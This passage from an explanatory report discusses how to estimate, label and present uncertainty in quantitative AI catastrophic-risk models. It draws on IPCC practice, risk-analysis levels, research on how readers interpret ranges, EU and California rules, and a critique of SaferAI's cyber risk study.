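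If an analyst pools the experts' estimates before running the model, the interval leaves out the disagreement between experts. The individual estimates should therefore appear next to the pooled figure. SaferAI's cyber study keeps the disagreement by using one randomly chosen expert's estimates in each run, which amounts to taking a simple mean across experts.

### How the climate panel labels its ranges

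The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) often publishes a model range with a lower probability than the models imply. For the warming and sea-level projections in its 2013 assessment, the panel calculated the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models' results, which covers 90% of them. It called this range "likely", to account for additional uncertainties and different levels of confidence in the models. On the panel's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The website GreenFacts reproduces both the table of projections and the scale.

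The panel kept the ends of the range and lowered the probability it assigned to the true value lying between them. Suppose an analyst did the same for the running example and gave the range 0.0004 to 0.23 a probability of exactly 66%. If the remaining probability is split equally between the two sides, the chance that the rate is above 0.23 rises from 5% to 17%. If the distribution is lognormal, the 90% interval widens to 0.00005 to 2.2.

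The panel assessed a separate range for temperatures over the following two decades. A chart in Hawkins's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows this "likely" range beside several 90% ranges from models. One of those starts from the observed temperature in 2012 and adds the models' predicted trends, so that an error in a model's starting temperature doesn't carry over into the forecast.

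The panel had good evidence for judging how much to trust its models. The IPCC (2017) compared its projections since 1990 with later measurements and found that carbon dioxide, global temperature and sea level were generally well within the projected ranges. Methane and nitrous oxide rose less than in the scenarios from its previous assessment. AI risk modellers have no such record, so they could copy the panel's label but would have no basis for choosing 66% over 50% or 80%.

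The IPCC reports confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence is a judgement in words about the evidence and how far it agrees, and likelihood is a probability based on statistics or expert judgement. An AI risk report could similarly state "90% interval under the model's assumptions; low confidence in the model", which expresses doubt about the model without inventing a corrected percentage.

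The panel also judged that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the seabed could push sea level substantially above the reported range this century. It had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre. An AI risk report could likewise describe a route that its interval omits, such as a catastrophe that an AI system causes on its own initiative, and give a rough limit for it if anyone can defend one.

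### How much analysis to report

Some decisions don't need an interval. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sets out six levels of treating uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) relates them to particular methods.

| Level | What the analyst provides | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, without numbers | AI could help groups cause catastrophes |
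| 1 | The worst case | No limit, because the lognormal curves have none |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 2 per year, with every input at its 95th percentile |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.01 per year, with every input at its median |
| 4 | One distribution combining chance and ignorance | 22% chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade |
| 5 | Chance and ignorance kept separate | Median chance of 9.5% in a decade, with a 90% interval of 0.4% to 90% |

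Level 0 is enough when a precaution is cheap and the decision is obvious, but Abrahamsson thinks few practical decisions about industrial hazards are like this. Worst cases are rarely useful either, because someone can always imagine a worse one.

Engineers most often use level 2, plausible upper bounds, but nobody can tell how cautious such a bound is. In the running example, combining three plausible upper values gives 2 per year, and under the model, the rate has only a 0.3% chance of exceeding that. Another analyst might offer the 95th percentile of the rate, 0.23 per year, as the plausible upper bound. Two risks can also rank differently by their upper bounds than by their means.

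The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) advises the US Environmental Protection Agency to choose how much analysis to do for a decision based on whether there is an emergency, how much scientists disagree, how easily the agency could reverse the decision, and how serious the harm would be. Deciding whether to release an open-weight AI model calls for a high level of analysis on most of these grounds, including reversibility, since nobody can recall the copies.

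Level 5 suits a regulator who could pay for research, while level 4 may be enough for an insurer. A higher level isn't always better, because separating chance from ignorance still requires choosing a shape for each distribution. For deep uncertainty, the Institute of Medicine recommends scenarios and robust decision-making. If experts can't defend a distribution for p, reporting the rate at several values of p is more honest than a level 5 analysis based on a guessed one.

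### How readers react to ranges

Analysts sometimes leave out ranges because they fear losing readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with five experiments on a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source was only slightly lower, mostly when the statement was in words rather than figures.

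These were facts about the present, with much narrower ranges than a catastrophe model produces. In the 1990s, Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic gave people in Oregon simulated news stories about environmental health risks, some with a range of estimates. Some readers saw an agency that discussed its uncertainty as honest but less competent. Readers also tended to find very low estimates, such as one in a million, less believable than one in a thousand.

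Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found in 2015 that some readers think the middle values of a range are more likely, while others see the distribution differently. Adding a best estimate made readers more likely to favour the middle, and simple graphs reduced the differences between readers. These differences matter when an interval is very lopsided. Someone who assumes that every rate between 0.0004 and 0.23 is equally likely will take about 0.115 as typical, which is more than ten times the median. An analyst should therefore always give the median, and preferably also a graph with a logarithmic scale.

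Readers tend to misread probabilities expressed only in words. In a study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they thought the phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range next to each phrase brought the answers closer to the official meanings.

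Vague probabilities also change what people choose. Suppose one urn holds 50 yellow and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them yellow. If every number of yellow balls from 10 to 100 is equally likely, the chance of drawing yellow from the second urn is 55%. Most people still prefer to draw from the first, where they know the chance is 50%. Readers may react to the width of a risk interval as well as to the average.

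Officials may want a single scenario to plan for. ADMLC (2014), a British committee on modelling how pollutants spread through the air, held three workshops on presenting uncertain estimates in an emergency. One was an exercise for the scientists who advise the government's crisis committee, and they expected to work with a "reasonable worst case". An analyst who must supply one should state its probability, for example "0.23 per year, with a 5% chance under the model that the rate is higher".

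### What the rules require

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and have the most capable models agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They can choose the form of the estimate, such as a probability distribution, a word like "moderate", or a position in a table of likelihood and impact.

Under the code, developers define levels of risk at which they will act. These levels must refer to what the AI system can do, and may also include risk estimates. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, and there are few past assessments of catastrophic AI risk to check for accuracy.

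California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't require developers to give a probability or specify how high a probability would be "material".

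The law sets a damage threshold, and estimates that use a different one aren't comparable. The model report counts only attacks that cost at least $100 billion. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, attacks that cost at least $1 billion would be 100 times as common, so a rate of 0.01 per year at the higher threshold would correspond to one per year at the lower.

AI companies' own thresholds mostly describe what a system can do. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley reviewed the cyber thresholds in several developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, includes AI that can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Meta's thresholds instead describe outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. The paper argues that thresholds should be quantitative and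 account for uncertainty, so that people can tell when a system is getting close to one.

One paper proposes using Bayesian networks to combine test results, data on attacks and expert judgement, and to update the estimate as new evidence arrives. Its case study breaks down AI's effect on phishing into measurable variables and combines them into a risk estimate. This could connect a company's capability tests to a limit on harm. The paper doesn't propose a single threshold, and a network's output is still a distribution, so someone has to decide which part of it to compare with the limit.

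### Comparing an estimate with a limit

Abrahamsson warns that comparing a risk estimate with an official limit is fairly arbitrary if the analyst hasn't described the uncertainty. Even with a full description, the result can depend on which statistic the analyst compares with the limit.

| | Original estimate | p known to within a factor of 3 | With a discrepancy factor of 10 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
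| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.16 |
| 95th percentile | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 0.1 | 11% | 6% | 16% |

The median is a poor choice because it passes in every column, however uncertain the analyst is. The original estimate also passes on the mean but fails on the 95th percentile. Requiring the 95th percentile to be below the limit is the same as allowing at most a 5% chance that the risk exceeds it.

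The mean is the natural choice for a regulator who wants to limit the expected number of catastrophes. But it depends heavily on the far upper tail, where the experts know least. Allowing for errors in the formula multiplies the mean by more than 2.5 but raises the chance of exceeding the limit only from 11% to 16%.

A percentile is less sensitive to the far tail than the mean is, and it gives developers a reason to collect evidence. Suppose one AI system has a rate known to be exactly 0.061, and another has the original estimate, whose mean is also 0.061. Both have the same expected number of catastrophes, but only the first passes a test based on the 95th percentile.

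However, a limit on the 95th percentile isn't always stricter than the same limit on the mean. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile when the top of the 90% interval is more than about 50,000 times the bottom. An estimate with a very high mean can then pass a test based only on the percentile.

Overconfidence makes an estimate more likely to pass, whichever statistic is used. The narrower range for p in one column could reflect more research or too much confidence in a guess. A regulator therefore has to check where the ranges came from before applying any test, and should choose the statistic before seeing the results.

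An analyst who doesn't know which statistic a reader will want can publish the mean and the chances of exceeding several limits. In the original estimate, the chance of exceeding 0.01 per year is 50%, the chance of exceeding 0.1 is 11%, and the chance of exceeding 1 is 0.8%. The Institute of Medicine suggests giving such probabilities for each policy option and letting the decision-maker choose which is acceptable. For example, with safeguards that cut p by 70%, the chance of exceeding 0.1 falls from 11% to about 3%.

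### Judging a published interval

A reader can check an interval by asking what it measures, what it includes and whether it is precise enough for the decision. The table applies these questions to SaferAI's cyber study.

| Question | SaferAI's cyber study |
|---|---|
| What are the output and period? | Expected loss per year, in US dollars, for each of nine kinds of attack |
| What level is the interval? | 50%, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, in the main charts |
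| Does it describe ignorance or variability? | Ignorance about an average, not good and bad years |
| Who supplied the inputs? | Nine human experts for AI's effect in one scenario, and a language model playing experts in the other eight |
| How are the inputs related? | Each run takes all its values from one expert and then draws them independently |
| What does it assume? | A given AI ability, and attackers with full access to it |
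| What does it leave out? | Defenders' reactions, entirely new kinds of attack, and separate estimates of extreme losses |
| Has anyone checked the output against events? | No, though specialists reviewed the baseline inputs |
| What do its makers recommend? | Using it to compare and prioritise risks, not using the exact numbers for decisions |

Readers can easily miss an interval's level. In the charts that compare risk with and without AI, the height of each bar is the mean loss with AI divided by the mean loss without it. The line over each bar covers only the middle 50% of the distribution. For a lognormal distribution, a 90% interval would be about 2.4 times as long on a logarithmic scale. The top of a bar can be above its entire line, as it is for the human experts' ransomware estimates.

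The lines also leave out uncertainty about risk without AI, because Murray and colleagues divide every simulated loss by one fixed baseline mean. If the mean loss were $300 million with AI and $100 million without it, the chart would show a threefold increase. But if the true baseline could be anywhere from $50 million to $200 million, and the loss with AI stayed the same, that loss could be 1.5 to 6 times the baseline. An error in the baseline would probably affect both figures, so the real range could be narrower, but the chart doesn't show it.

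Murray and colleagues looked for attacks that had been common in the past and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The average increase across their nine scenarios would therefore probably overstate the increase across all cybercrime. The losses from the nine scenarios also don't add up to a global total, because many kinds of attack are missing.

The study is most useful for comparing the four factors within the ransomware scenario, where human experts supplied the estimates. A cybersecurity team could use it to decide whether to study the number of attackers or the size of ransoms first. The other eight scenarios provide weaker support for such choices because they rely on simulated experts. A regulator with a limit on catastrophic harm could not use any of the nine intervals directly, because none gives the probability that a single attack exceeds a stated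 amount of damage.
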